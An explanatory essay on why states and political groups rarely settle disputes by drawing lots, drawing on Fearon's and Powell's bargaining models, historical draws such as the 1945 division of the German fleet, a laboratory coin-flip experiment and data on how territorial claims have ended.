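# Why states and political groups almost never settle disputes by lottery

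## What settling by lot means, and how rarely states do it

A lottery settlement is an agreement, made before the draw, that a random device with stated odds will decide who gets a disputed thing. The device can be a coin, slips of paper in a hat or a computer's random number generator. The odds need not be even, so an urn with seventy red balls and thirty white ones would also work. Two brothers who toss a coin for their father's watch have made a lottery settlement, and two governments that claim the same island could in principle do the same. Governments almost never do, which seems odd because a draw costs almost nothing compared with a war.

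Court rulings, the random selection of officials, and war can also look like settlement by lot, but they differ from it. Judges decide on evidence and argument, and the losing side hears why it lost, even when the ruling was as hard to predict as a coin toss. Randomly selecting officials, such as jurors, settles who will decide a dispute but leaves the dispute itself open. War involves a good deal of luck, and *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) describes it as a "costly lottery" in which one side wins with some probability, the winner takes what it wants, and both suffer losses from the fighting. But the two sides in a war have not agreed to the odds or promised to abide by the result.

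### A prize of 100

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with small numbers. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 to each. Either can start a war. Each has an even chance of winning it, and fighting costs each side 20 whoever wins. A's war value, meaning what it expects to get from fighting after its costs, is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30,

and B's is the same. Neither will willingly accept less than 30. The 20 covers lives and money alike, and it is relative to the prize: a side that cares little about winning has a high cost of war in this sense even if few of its soldiers would die.

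If the prize is money or farmland, the two sides can split it. Any split that gives each side more than 30 is better for both than war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. The range exists because war would destroy a total of 40, which the two sides can share if they stay at peace.

An indivisible stake is one that only one side can hold, or that the sides treat as impossible to share. Fearon's example is which prince sits on the throne of Spain. If the prize is indivisible, either A gets 100 and B gets nothing, or the reverse. The side due to get nothing would do better to fight for an expected 30, so the bargaining range is empty, even though a war would still destroy 40. An even draw restores the range because each side expects 50 before the draw, well above 30.

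After the draw, the loser holds nothing, and if its chances in a war have not changed, fighting is still worth 30 to it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that both sides would gain from an agreement but at least one would later have reason to break it.

Fearon grants that indivisible stakes could logically cause wars between rational states, but he finds this explanation weak because states can pay each other, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. If he is right, explaining a war over an indivisible stake also requires explaining why nobody drew lots. He suspects that the reason is usually domestic politics or some other mechanism, and rarely the stake itself. He remarks that before the Franco-Prussian War, doubtless no one thought of having the rival candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, and that alternating kings would have broken so many conventions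 that no government could have won support for the idea at home.

### What lots have decided

States have used lots for procedure, such as choosing commissioners to settle a dispute. The *Treaty of Amity, Commerce and Navigation* of 1794 between Britain and the United States, which Americans call the Jay Treaty, provided for this in three disputes. The first was about the border. The peace treaty after the War of Independence had made the river St. Croix part of the boundary, but the two governments could not agree which river that was. Under Article V, each government would name a commissioner, and the two commissioners would choose a third. If they could not agree, each would propose one person, and they would draw one of the two names by lot with both of them present. Articles VI and VII also used lots for disputes over debts that Americans owed to British creditors from before the peace,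 and over merchants' losses from captures at sea. In both cases, each side would have two commissioners, and the four would choose a fifth unanimously or, failing that, by lot.

That fifth seat mattered because the boards decided by majority. If each side's commissioners voted together, the fifth vote settled every claim. If each government had put forward a friend for the seat, the draw would in effect have decided which side had the majority. Even so, the draw only picked a judge. The commissioners swore to decide impartially on the evidence. Both governments promised to treat the ruling on the St. Croix as final, but the lot could settle only who judged which river it was. The lot was also only for deadlocks, so it might never be used.

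A better-known case is the division of the German navy. At the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had to decide what to do with the ships that were left. The U.S. State Department's *Report by the Technical Subcommittee on Disposition of the German Navy* (1945) contains the terms that naval delegates drafted on 31 July. The three powers would divide the surface fleet equally, and a commission with two members from each would recommend who got which ships. According to Military Review's *How the German fleet was divided. Part I*, the senior naval commanders argued at length that evening until the Soviet navy chief, Nikolai Kuznetsov, proposed sorting the ships into three roughly equal groups and drawing lots, which the others accepted. Kuznetsov's part in the idea is uncertain, because this is a popular article with a Russian slant and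 the subcommittee's report, which came out of a morning meeting, has nothing on lots.

The draw itself has somewhat better support. By 19 October the commission had divided the remaining surface ships into three lists. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2019), the American captain Arthur Graubart proposed writing each list on a card, putting the cards in his hat and letting the Soviets draw first. Graubart drew the list with the best ship, the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen*, which the Americans wanted mainly to keep anyone else from having it. The website Pacific Wrecks also says that Graubart drew the cruiser, but dates the draw to 13 December. October seems more likely, because the commission signed its final report on 6 December, according to Waller's *The Potsdam Agreement and the Tripartite Naval Commission*.

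Before anyone drew from the hat, the allies had settled nearly everything important by ordinary bargaining. They had agreed to take a third each and had left France out. Britain favoured a French share, but Waller writes that the Soviet Union vetoed it. The draw only decided which power got which third. The allies seem to have divided the submarines without a draw. Waller describes an allocation of ten boats to each power on 10 October, which the commission then revised several times because it allowed the powers to swap boats. By January 1946, Britain was offering France warships, according to *Germ Fleet Remnants*, a newspaper report on Papers Past.

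Two years later four powers divided Japan's smaller warships in much the same way. In the U.S. State Department's *The Embassy of the Soviet Union to the Department of State* (1947), Moscow accepted the American plan for a division and suggested that representatives of the four governments work out the groups of ships on the spot. The New Zealand newspaper item *Japanese Warships Being Handed Over* (Levin Chronicle, 1947) reports that 32 escort destroyers would go to the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, eight to each, as "decided by lots drawn in Tokio". Time describes a crowded auditorium and a floodlit stage, with five former staff officers of the Imperial Navy in dark, wrinkled suits as official witnesses. It is hard to believe that any of the four would have gone to war over second-hand destroyers, and the country losing them had no say. These draws saved the allies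 a quarrel among themselves, but they did not replace a war, as the draw between A and B would.

The closest case to A and B comes from organised crime. Fearon mentions in one sentence, citing Diego Gambetta's book on the Sicilian Mafia, that Mafia dons "apparently" avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. The case is useful because the families were armed, could hardly take such a dispute to court, and had violence as the alternative. But a building contract is a matter of money, and there will usually be another one, so a family that loses one draw has a reason to accept the loss: it may win the next. A state that has lost a province has no such reason. One hedged sentence is also thin support for a case on which the comparison relies so heavily.

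Within states, lots are used to break ties. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, note that some jurisdictions settle a tied election with a coin flip, and that others use one to choose between two companies with equal bids for a government contract. The tied election is the only case in this record where a lot decides who gets political power. The lot is used only when the voters have split exactly. The rule normally predates the tie, so nobody knew whom it would favour, and the loser lives under a legal order that will enforce the result.

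### How far "almost never" holds

States and political groups use lots to settle procedure, ties and small stakes, especially stakes that recur or that the parties can divide into nearly equal bundles. They hardly ever use lots to decide territory, sovereignty or who governs.

Kimbrough and colleagues call such devices "common in practice", so they would probably object even to "almost never". Their modern examples include a Florida judge who made opposing lawyers settle a disagreement by rock-paper-scissors, and the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's, which played the same game for the right to sell $17.8 million worth of art. Both were private disputes in which someone with authority over both players backed the game. Their most political example is the oracle at Delphi, where a priestess answered Greek city-states' controversial questions with a yes or no. Kimbrough and colleagues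 interpret her answers as a randomising device that the cities obeyed while they were roughly equal in strength. But the cities thought they were consulting Apollo and had not agreed on any odds, so this was not a lottery settlement by the definition above. The paper illustrates the idea with a dispute between Athens and Sparta that it labels hypothetical.

Their laboratory experiment is more useful here. They recruited 180 students and had them compete in pairs, round after round, for a prize of 100 tokens. Players could spend their own tokens to raise their chances of winning. In some sessions, the two could first agree to a fair coin flip instead of competing. This option made contests rarer, most of all between players of similar strength. It also reduced them when one player was four times as strong as the other, although the theory predicted that the stronger player would always refuse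 the flip. So people do not seem to object to coin flips as such, at least when the stakes are small. But the result was automatically binding once both players had agreed to the flip, and no government can count on that.

The claim that states and political groups "almost never" settle disputes by lot rests on examples rather than a count. A proper count would have to cover all the disputes in which a draw was possible, including those where an envoy suggested one in private and got nowhere. Neither Fearon nor Kimbrough and colleagues attempt this. Fearon says only that creating intermediate settlements with cash, linkages or randomisation "often seems difficult or impossible" for states in a dispute. The claim is firmer for large stakes than for small ones. A modern province that changed hands by lot would be famous, so the scarcity of such stories is some evidence that it rarely happens.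 But when two delegations pick a committee chair by lot, they leave hardly any record of it, so there may be a great many such cases.

### The steps a proposal has to pass

Suppose A's envoy offers B an even draw for the prize of 100. Both sides must conclude that the draw is better than fighting, which is harder if they disagree about who would win. They must also prefer it to dividing the prize, paying for it, or going to an arbitrator. The draw also has to make up for whatever fighting does that a draw cannot, such as showing who is stronger. The leaders must then sign an agreement that may lose them their jobs if the draw goes against them, and whoever has to ratify it at home must consent.

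After that, the public will want a reason for the outcome. Some may hold the prize sacred and find it insulting to gamble for it. Other rivals may conclude that a state which settles its claims by coin toss is unwilling to fight. Finally, the loser has to hand over the prize even though a war is still worth 30 to it.

A proposal must overcome all nine of these obstacles, so a good bargain could be rare even if no single obstacle is very large. To use invented figures, if a proposal had a 70 percent chance of overcoming each obstacle, and the chances were independent, it would overcome all nine about 4 percent of the time. Several of the obstacles exist only because people govern themselves through leaders, legislatures and publics, so AI systems that bargain for themselves or for human principals might not face all of them.

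## Showing that a lottery would leave both sides better off than fighting

If the two sides are equally likely to win a war and would suffer equal losses, each expects 50 from a lottery and 30 from fighting. Real rivals are seldom so evenly matched, so A's envoy needs an argument that holds for any chance of winning and any losses from fighting.

### The bargaining range

Fearon's model supplies most of it. Picture the disputed territory as a line from 0 to 1, and let x be the share that A holds. A wants x to be as close to 1 as possible, and B wants it close to 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything. Otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, on the same scale as the prize. A therefore expects

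p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

from a war, and B expects 1 − p − cB. A prefers a peaceful share x to war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B gets 1 − x, so it prefers peace whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Every x between p − cA and p + cB suits both sides, and this is the bargaining range. In the running example it goes from 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or from 30 to 70 on a prize of 100.

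The width of the range is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, and does not depend on p. A change in military strength shifts the range but does not close it. If A's chance of winning rose from 50 to 80 percent, the range would run from 60 to 100. B would have to give up much more, but there would still be deals that both preferred to fighting.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this. The states must know there is one true probability of A winning, even if their estimates of it differ. They must not be fond of risk. A settlement must also be possible at every point on the line. An indivisible prize violates the last assumption, because only x = 0 and x = 1 are possible, and both lie outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

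A draw can stand in for the divisions that an indivisible prize rules out. If A gets the prize with probability q, and neither side minds risk, the draw is worth q to A and 1 − q to B, the same as if they had divided the prize at x = q. Any draw that gives A a chance between 30 and 70 percent is better than war for both sides, so the envoy does not have to offer even odds, though each side would bargain for a better chance.

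Fearon makes the point without algebra, remarking that states could in principle "randomize among a fixed number of possible solutions". He suspects that domestic politics stops them, and he supports this by comparing periods. Although land was as divisible as ever, leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries could not divide and trade it as easily as rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth, partly because nationalism had changed domestic politics. This is a good reason to look for the obstacle inside states, but the comparison is about dividing and trading land, and applying it to lotteries requires a further guess.

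### The same war without the destruction

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell rejects Fearon's concession that an indivisible prize could, in principle, leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. He argues that such a settlement always exists, because the sides can hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning the prize as war would, and avoid the damage of fighting.

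Powell measures the cost of fighting as the fraction d of the prize that it destroys. A wins the rest with probability p, so a war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Suppose instead that the two sides agree to a draw that gives the whole prize to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. The draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more than the war is worth to either side whenever d is above zero. Powell calls this draw the equivalent costless lottery. It gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. In the running example, a war would destroy 40 out of 100, so d is 0.4. The war is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 to each side, and the draw is worth 50.

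Fearon's and Powell's ways of counting the costs of war give the same answer only when the odds are even. If A had an 80 percent chance of winning and each side lost a fixed 20, A would expect 60 from a war and B would expect nothing. If the war instead destroyed 40 percent of the prize, A would expect 48 and B would expect 12. A lottery with the same 80 to 20 odds is better for both sides either way, but in the first case each gains 20, while in the second A gains 32 and B gains only 8. How the costs are divided therefore affects how strongly each side should prefer the lottery, but both should still prefer it to war.

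The argument applies to any process for settling the dispute, not only a single battle. Powell allows, for example, a long crisis with offers, threats and several campaigns. Whatever the process, A prevails with some probability and B with some probability, and part of the prize is used up. A lottery with the same probabilities saves that part. The proof only requires that both sides lose something by going through the process.

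Part of the disagreement between Fearon and Powell is over whether to count lotteries as possible settlements when asking if the bargaining range is empty. Fearon had already mentioned random allocation, and Powell cites the passage as a source for his own analysis. The answer matters in practice because several scholars explain wars by the nature of what is at stake. Toft, whom Powell gives as an example, traces ethnic violence to territory that the groups regard as indivisible. If Powell is right, this explanation is incomplete. He accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but his own explanation is that nobody can hold the loser to the result. Similarly, two firms in a contract dispute gain little from arbitration if the loser can go to court anyway.

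#### States that like to gamble

Fearon had to exclude risk-loving states, because if both leaders like gambling enough, at least one will reject any given division. Suppose each side values a share of x out of 100 at x²/100. The whole prize is still worth 100, but half is worth only 25. A war at even odds is still worth 50 − 20 = 30. To match that, each side would need a share of about 55, so no division would keep the peace, even if the prize were perfectly divisible.

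The draw is still better than war for both sides, because it is worth 50 to each and the war is worth only 30. A leader who likes war for the gamble should like the draw even better, since it offers the same gamble at the same odds without the losses of war. Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out to him in private correspondence. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such a taste for gambling, which he compares to that of compulsive gamblers, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. Including such leaders therefore probably matters more for the logic of the argument than for explaining past wars.

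The argument requires the lottery to include every way the war could end, each with the same probability as in the war. If there were a one-in-five chance of a stalemate that left the border where it was, one slip in five would have to be marked "no change".

Powell also applies the argument to surprise attacks. Suppose that whichever side strikes first wins 80 percent of the time. A successful surprise is then worth 80 − 20 = 60 to the attacker, and no draw can be worth that much to both sides. But only one side can strike first. If both rush to attack and each has an even chance of being first, war is worth 30 to each, less than the 50 each would get from an even draw. However, either side could agree to the draw and attack the night before. Powell therefore treats first-strike advantages as another reason why states cannot trust an agreement, even though a good one exists.

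#### Agreeing on the odds

The argument so far assumes that A and B agree on p. Powell assumes complete information, meaning that both sides assign the same probabilities to every outcome. If they disagree, "the same odds as the war" means different odds to each side. In the running example, an even draw still beats war for both sides even if they disagree somewhat, as long as each puts its own chance of winning below 70 percent. But if each is 80 percent sure of victory, each expects 60 from a war, and no draw can satisfy both.

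### When one side is stronger

So far the cost of the war has been a fixed number, but states decide for themselves how much to put into a fight. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, the manuscript of their coin-flip paper, allow for this with a model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each side chooses how much effort to spend, and it loses what it spends whether it wins or not. Its chance of winning is its own effective effort divided by the total. Strength multiplies effort, so if A's effort counts three times as much as B's, and they spend eA and eB, A wins with probability

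3eA / (3eA + eB).

Each side keeps spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to what it expects to win. At any pair of efforts, the side spending less gains more from an extra unit, whichever side is stronger, so both stop only when they spend the same amount. If their strengths are a and b and the prize is worth v, each spends vab/(a + b)². Here that is 100 × 3 × 1 / 4² = 18.75. If A spent 19.75 instead, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.96 of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.96 units, slightly less than the extra unit it spent.

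A then wins with probability 0.75. A's expected payoff is 75 − 18.75 = 56.25, and B's is 25 − 18.75 = 6.25. The contest wastes 37.5 of the prize.

Suppose the envoy now proposes a fair coin toss. B should accept, because 50 is more than the 6.25 it expects from fighting, but A should refuse, because 50 is less than its 56.25. A draw that gives A a 75 percent chance is worth 75 to A and 25 to B, so each gains the 18.75 it would have spent on fighting. Any draw that gives A a chance between 56.25 and 93.75 percent would leave both better off than fighting.

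In this model, the stronger side should turn down a fair coin toss if its effort counts more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival's, which gives it more than a 71 percent chance of winning a contest. A lottery saves the most effort when the sides are evenly matched. In a contest for a prize worth 100, each would put in effort worth 25 and expect a net gain of 25, so fighting would use up half the prize.

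Kimbrough and colleagues point out that some draw would therefore suit both sides, however unequal they are. But to propose a draw at 75 to 25, the two sides have to put a number on their relative strength, and the weaker one has to formally accept the smaller number. A fair coin avoids that argument, so it is probably the easiest draw to propose, but a much stronger side has good reason to refuse it.

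Even between equals, a proposal to hold a lottery can fail in the model. A single refusal starts the contest, so a side that expects its rival to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. Kimbrough and colleagues consider this outcome unstable because a side that switches to accepting cannot end up worse off and may end up better off.

### Students with a coin

They tested the model in the experiment with 180 students. Of these, 92 simply competed for the prize, and 88 could first choose a coin flip. The prize was 100 tokens called francs, worth four dollars in total. In each round with the coin-flip option, both players said whether they wanted the computer to flip a coin for the prize. If either said no, they competed by buying lottery tickets. In the more unequal version, one franc bought the stronger player eight tickets and the weaker player two.

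In both versions, one player was stronger than the other. Of the 88 students, 46 played the more balanced version, in which the stronger player's effort counted 1.5 times as much as the weaker player's. The contest should then be worth 36 to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker, so both should always accept the coin flip. For the other 42 students, the ratio was four to one. There the contest should be worth 64 to the stronger player and 4 to the weaker, so the stronger player should always refuse. The table compares these predictions with what Kimbrough and colleagues observed.

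| | Strength 1.5 to 1 | Strength 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player accepted the coin | 67% (predicted 100%) | 40% (predicted 0%) |
| Weaker player accepted the coin | 87% (predicted 100%) | 94% (predicted 100%) |
| Rounds that ended in a contest | 40% (predicted 0%) | 63% (predicted 100%) |
| Value left after spending, with the coin on offer | 75.8 (predicted 100) | 76.1 (predicted 68) |
| Value left after spending, with no coin on offer | 44.9 (predicted 52) | 54.8 (predicted 68) |

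The option of a coin flip considerably reduced waste in both versions. Pairs that fought spent about as much as pairs that never had the option, so the savings came from avoided contests. The weaker players behaved much as the model predicts, but the stronger ones did not. In the balanced version, the stronger players refused the coin a third of the time, even though they earned only about 32 francs on average from a contest and could expect 50 from the coin. In the unequal version, they accepted it 40 percent of the time, although the contest should have paid them more.

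Kimbrough and colleagues rule out several explanations because each would shift both results in the same direction. Players who disliked risk or inequality should have fought too little in both versions, and spiteful players should have fought too much in both. The researchers suggest that some players made mistakes. Because the predicted rates are 0 and 100 percent, any mistake moves the average towards the middle. Mistakes therefore explain the direction of the errors but hardly their size, since the students had taken a quiz on the rules and played thirty rounds.

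Their other suggestion, that the stronger player had little at stake in the choice, seems more convincing. Choosing correctly was worth 14 francs (56 cents) in either version, and the experimenters paid for only four of the thirty rounds. The weaker player stood to lose 34 or 46 francs if the coin flip didn't happen.

Two features of the design may have made the coin more popular than it would be between states. In the unequal version, stronger players refused it more often as the rounds went on, so some of the early acceptances may have come from inexperience. Everyone also knew that they would swap roles and face a new partner after fifteen rounds. Students may have been more generous while strong because they expected to become the weak player, but a great power does not expect to trade places with its neighbour.

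#### Offers that follow strength

Players in this experiment could not propose a draw at 80 to 20, the odds Powell's argument implies for the unequal pairs. Kimbrough and colleagues leave lotteries with unequal odds to future research. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested something similar by offering pairs of players a division of the prize, with each player's share equal to that player's chance of winning a contest. In their more unequal version, the offer came to about 78 for the stronger player and 22 for the weaker. They could expect only about 60 and 5 from the contest, so both stood to gain by accepting.

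With offers like these, very unequal pairs did not fight significantly more often than nearly equal ones. This supports the idea that a fair coin fails between unequal sides because it has the wrong odds. But many pairs still fought, and the weaker player was now more likely to be the one who refused. Herbst and colleagues note that the weaker player gave up money by fighting, in return for a small chance of ending up ahead of the stronger one. If that was the motive, a lottery might prevent more fights than a division in the same proportions, because a player who accepts a 22 percent chance of the whole prize could still finish ahead, which is impossible with a guaranteed 22 out of 100.

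#### What a laboratory can show

The students knew the value of the 100-franc prize, the rules of the contest and how strong the other player was. The computer enforced the result of the coin flip. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) dropped this assumption in a later experiment by letting losers reject the result. Unlike the parties to many political disputes, the students did not have to explain a loss to a parliament and had not lost relatives in earlier fighting over the prize.

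The students' readiness to use the coin suggests that the arithmetic does not put people off. But it is weak evidence about large stakes, because someone who will flip a coin for four dollars may not flip one for a province. The experiment also removed publics, parliaments, history and the problem of enforcement together, so it cannot show which of them matters most. Herbst and colleagues concede that laboratory work on war sidesteps "highly relevant issues", but it lets an experimenter change the players' relative strength alone, which nobody can do with two countries.

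## Checking whether dividing, paying or arbitrating would do better

The simplest explanation for the rarity of lotteries is that something better is usually available. Even if B's advisers accept that an even draw is better than war, they may still ask why they should gamble for the prize when they could settle for half of it.

### Why a sure half beats an even chance

So far, a 50 percent chance of 100 has counted as equal to a certain 50. Most people would rather have the certain 50, and economists call this preference risk aversion. They represent it with a utility curve on which each extra unit adds less than the one before. If a share of the prize runs from 0 to 1 and its utility is the square root of the share, half the prize is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. An even draw for the whole is worth

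0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.50.

A side with these preferences would give up the draw for any certain share above a quarter, because √0.25 is 0.5.

Fearon points out that risk aversion widens the bargaining range, and that if both sides are risk-averse, a range would exist even if war were costless. With square-root utility and a costless war at even odds, both sides would prefer any split between 25–75 and 75–25 to fighting. If war also lowers each side's utility by 0.2, the expected utility of fighting falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the range widens to splits between 9–91 and 91–9.

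But war is also a gamble, and the risk-averse side values it at 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the draw. Risk aversion therefore explains why states would divide a prize rather than draw lots for it, but not why they would fight rather than draw lots. Risk aversion also stops mattering if the prize is truly indivisible, because there are then only two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, and an even draw is worth 0.5 whatever the shape of the utility curve between them.

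### The alternatives to a draw

Division fails when no possible split falls inside the bargaining range. Suppose A and B, both indifferent to risk, dispute two islands worth 80 and 20, and neither island can be split. The side offered the small island would rather fight, because it expects to get 30 from fighting. Drawing lots for both islands would solve this, but drawing lots for the large one and giving the small one to the loser would be safer, because each side would still expect 50 and the loser would get 20 instead of nothing. The Allies did something similar with the German fleet when they divided the ships into three lists before drawing lots.

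A could take the whole prize and pay B anything between 30 and 70 in cash. Fearon notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism, and that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Threats of force made in the U.S. Senate apparently made Napoleon more willing to sell Louisiana. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war anyway.

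A sale can fail because the buyer has no money, and in that case a lottery has a real advantage because it requires none. But perhaps more often, a sale fails because a government cannot be seen to sell, or because its people would refuse any price. A government that cannot sell a province for these reasons is unlikely to be able to stake it on a lottery either.

Linkage means trading one issue for another. Bahrain and Qatar each had a claim they might have traded, according to Emilia Powell and Krista Wiegand's *The Peaceful Resolution of Territorial and Maritime Disputes* (2023). Whenever Qatar raised its claim to the Hawar Islands, Bahrain reaffirmed its own claim to Zubarah. Yet over 30 years the two states made 32 proposals for how to settle the dispute, and only one was for direct negotiations. The International Court of Justice eventually gave each of them part of the territory. One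 reason states fail to link issues, according to the political scientist James Morrow, whom Fearon cites, is that each has private information the other lacks.

Alternation can match the odds of any lottery. In Fearon's mock timetable for the Spanish throne in 1870, one prince reigns for three years and the other for one, which gives the first a 75 percent share of the time. The arrangement would have broken too many conventions to win support at home, and a king could also have filled the army with friends during his three years and then refused to leave. Alternation requires a peaceful handover at every turn, whereas a lottery requires only one. But choosing a king by lot would also have broken many conventions, so ruling out alternation does not make a lottery workable in this case.

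Arbitration and court rulings are the closest alternatives to a lottery, because both sides agree in advance to accept a decision they do not control. A court can also divide the territory, as it did for Bahrain and Qatar. *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006) counts dozens of territorial disputes that governments resolved through arbitration or courts in the twentieth century. One explanation it tests for this choice is that a ruling gives leaders political cover at home.

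Leaders still avoid courts. The Carter Center's *Solving Territorial Conflicts* gives three reasons: rulings on borders are unpredictable, politicians are often unwilling to risk losing territory, and the finality of a ruling makes them nervous. All three also apply to a lottery, although its odds are known and it needs neither a judge both sides trust nor law that covers the case. A lottery is therefore most attractive when the legal claims are evenly balanced or no acceptable judge exists.

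Courts may also influence disputes they never hear. Mitchell and Owsiak (2020) argue that once two states have agreed on a court, they know how it reasons and want to avoid the cost of going there, so they negotiate or use a mediator instead. A draw could work the same way. If a treaty provided for an even draw whenever talks failed, two sides with square-root utility would each accept any share above 25 to avoid it, and the draw would hardly ever happen. The lots in the Jay Treaty were a fallback of this kind, though only for choosing commissioners. Counting actual draws could therefore understate their influence, but there is no sign that states have set up such a fallback for territory itself.

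### How territorial disputes have ended

The fullest count comes from the Issue Correlates of War project, in which political scientists record what states dispute and how they handle it. *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* (Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay 2017) identifies 843 cases in which one state officially claimed specific territory that another held, 736 of which had ended by 2001. Many treaties only formalized an outcome already decided by force, so the table gives the figures in two ways, with the right-hand column counting those settlements as conquests.

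| How the claim ended | As first recorded | Military results counted as conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation between the two states | 34.4% | 28.9% |
| Military conquest | 9.2% | 25.1% |
| Challenger dropped the claim | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Binding decision by a third party | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Peace conference | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Non-binding help, such as mediation | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Plebiscite | 1.2% | 1.1% |
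| Other, such as a claimant ceasing to exist | 15.9% | 15.1% |

Negotiation comes first in both columns. Together with mediation, binding decisions, conferences and plebiscites, it accounts for 59 percent of endings in the first column and 44 percent in the second. The table has no row for lotteries, but some claims may still have ended with one, because two governments that agreed to draw lots could be counted under negotiation.

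The figures also suggest why the state in possession would refuse a draw. In 58 percent of the 843 cases, no state threatened, displayed or used force over the claim. A state that holds an island and expects no attack would lose half the island's value, on average, by agreeing to an even draw. Powell's equivalent costless lottery is attractive only to a state that would otherwise have to fight.

States also have many chances to try something else. *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set*, last updated in 2019, has full records for 191 claims, all from the Americas and Western Europe. These records list 1,004 attempts at peaceful settlement, an average of about five per claim, and 205 militarised disputes.

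A newer dataset, described in *The Peaceful Resolution of Territorial Disputes dataset, 1945–2015* (Wiegand, Powell and McDowell, 2021), records the methods that states proposed, including those the other side never took up. Its categories are negotiation, non-binding help from third parties, arbitration and court rulings, so an offer to draw lots would have no category of its own. *Territorial Disputes and Their Settlement Under International Law* (Tuulaikhuu Enkhee, 2026) finds that negotiation predominated in the same period, and that states became less likely to choose a binding method the longer a dispute lasted. This counts against the idea that states will turn to lotteries once everything else has failed, since they seem least willing to hand over the decision in the disputes that have resisted compromise longest.

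States may not pick whichever method works best, though. In the replication data for *Conflict Management as an Insular Strategy?* (Owsiak and Mitchell, 2025), pairs of states tend to handle a dispute as they handled earlier ones of the same type, especially if the method took few resources. Past success with a method did not make them use it more. If habit matters this much, lotteries are at a disadvantage whatever their merits, because hardly any pair of states has used one before.

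### A draw for the American budget

The same comparison applies to disputes inside a state. After the U.S. government shutdowns of 2018–19, the mathematician Leonard Wapner proposed breaking budget deadlocks with a biased coin (*Fair and Efficient by Chance*, Chance, 2019). In his simplified version of the dispute, Democrats want help for young immigrants who came illegally as children, and Republicans want a border wall. If they cannot agree, the government shuts down, which both consider the worst outcome.

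Each party first puts numbers on the outcomes. With a shutdown at 0, Wapner gives Democrats 2 for the immigration measure and 1 for the wall, and Republicans 1 and 3. He then applies a rule from the mathematician John Nash, who showed that a few conditions of fairness and efficiency leave only one acceptable solution. It is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over deadlock. If the immigration measure wins with probability q, Democrats expect 1 + q and Republicans expect 3 − 2q. The product

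(1 + q)(3 − 2q)

is highest when q is one quarter. So the coin should favour the wall by three to one, and the parties expect 1.25 and 2.5.

Wapner names no politician who took up the idea, so one can only infer why the parties have not adopted it. He raises the objections that a coin toss may not reflect the will of the people and that a party could lie about its numbers. He replies that lying can backfire, but in his own example it could greatly benefit the party that lied. If Democrats claimed that the wall was no better for them than a shutdown, and Republicans stayed honest, the rule would raise the immigration measure's chance from 25 to 75 percent. By the Democrats' true numbers, their expected value would rise from 1.25 to 1.75. Republicans would have the same temptation, and if both parties exaggerated enough, there would be no draw that both claimed to prefer to a shutdown, so the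 government would shut down.

The more basic problem is that the stakes can be divided. Congress can fund half a wall or pass both measures in one bill, and the model leaves out both possibilities. It also treats a shutdown as final, but in practice the parties keep bargaining, and each may hope the other will soon give way. By contrast, Wapner mentions that Virginia held a lottery in 2018 to settle a tied election for a House of Delegates seat, which could not be divided between the two candidates.

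### Where no compromise was found

The main reason disputes that ended peacefully didn't use lotteries is probably that better settlements were available. When states can trade land, money or other claims, a draw adds risk for no benefit. A state that already holds what is in dispute and fears no attack has no reason to gamble on it.

The explanation tells us much less about the quarter of territorial claims that ended by conquest. The two world wars strongly affect that figure, since nearly half of all the claims that ended did so between 1900 and 1945, but states still fight each other. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in its records, which begin in 1946. Not all of them are about territory. When a dispute ends in war, a better settlement may have existed in theory, but the two sides did not reach it.

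Whatever prevented a compromise in these cases may also have prevented a lottery. This is plausible when both sides are overconfident about winning, or when neither trusts the other to keep an agreement. It is less plausible when both sides would have accepted a compromise but the prize could not be divided, because a lottery doesn't require dividing it. A lottery should have the clearest advantage in those disputes, and the existence of better settlements cannot explain why the two sides didn't use one.

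## Allowing for what fighting does that a draw cannot

In a war, unlike a draw, armies make choices, the two sides learn about each other as they fight, somebody holds the disputed land in the meantime, and the loser usually comes out weaker. Fearon and Powell both treat war as a lottery with costs attached, and a draw could replace it if that were all it was.

Powell replies that any contest for the prize, however complicated, has a matching lottery that gives the same odds without using up resources. Suppose A and B hold two forts each, the winner of each battle takes one fort from the other, and the war ends when one side holds all four. If A has a two-thirds chance of winning each battle, then in any two battles it is four times as likely to win both as to lose both. If each side wins one, they are back where they started. A therefore wins the war 80 percent of the time, and a lottery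 with 80 to 20 odds gives the same chances without the battles.

This works only if both sides agree on the odds and the draw covers every way the war could end. Effort during the war doesn't prevent either condition from being met, but hidden strength prevents the sides from agreeing on the odds. It is very hard to make the draw cover every ending when war weakens the loser, or when one side gains from holding the prize during the fighting.

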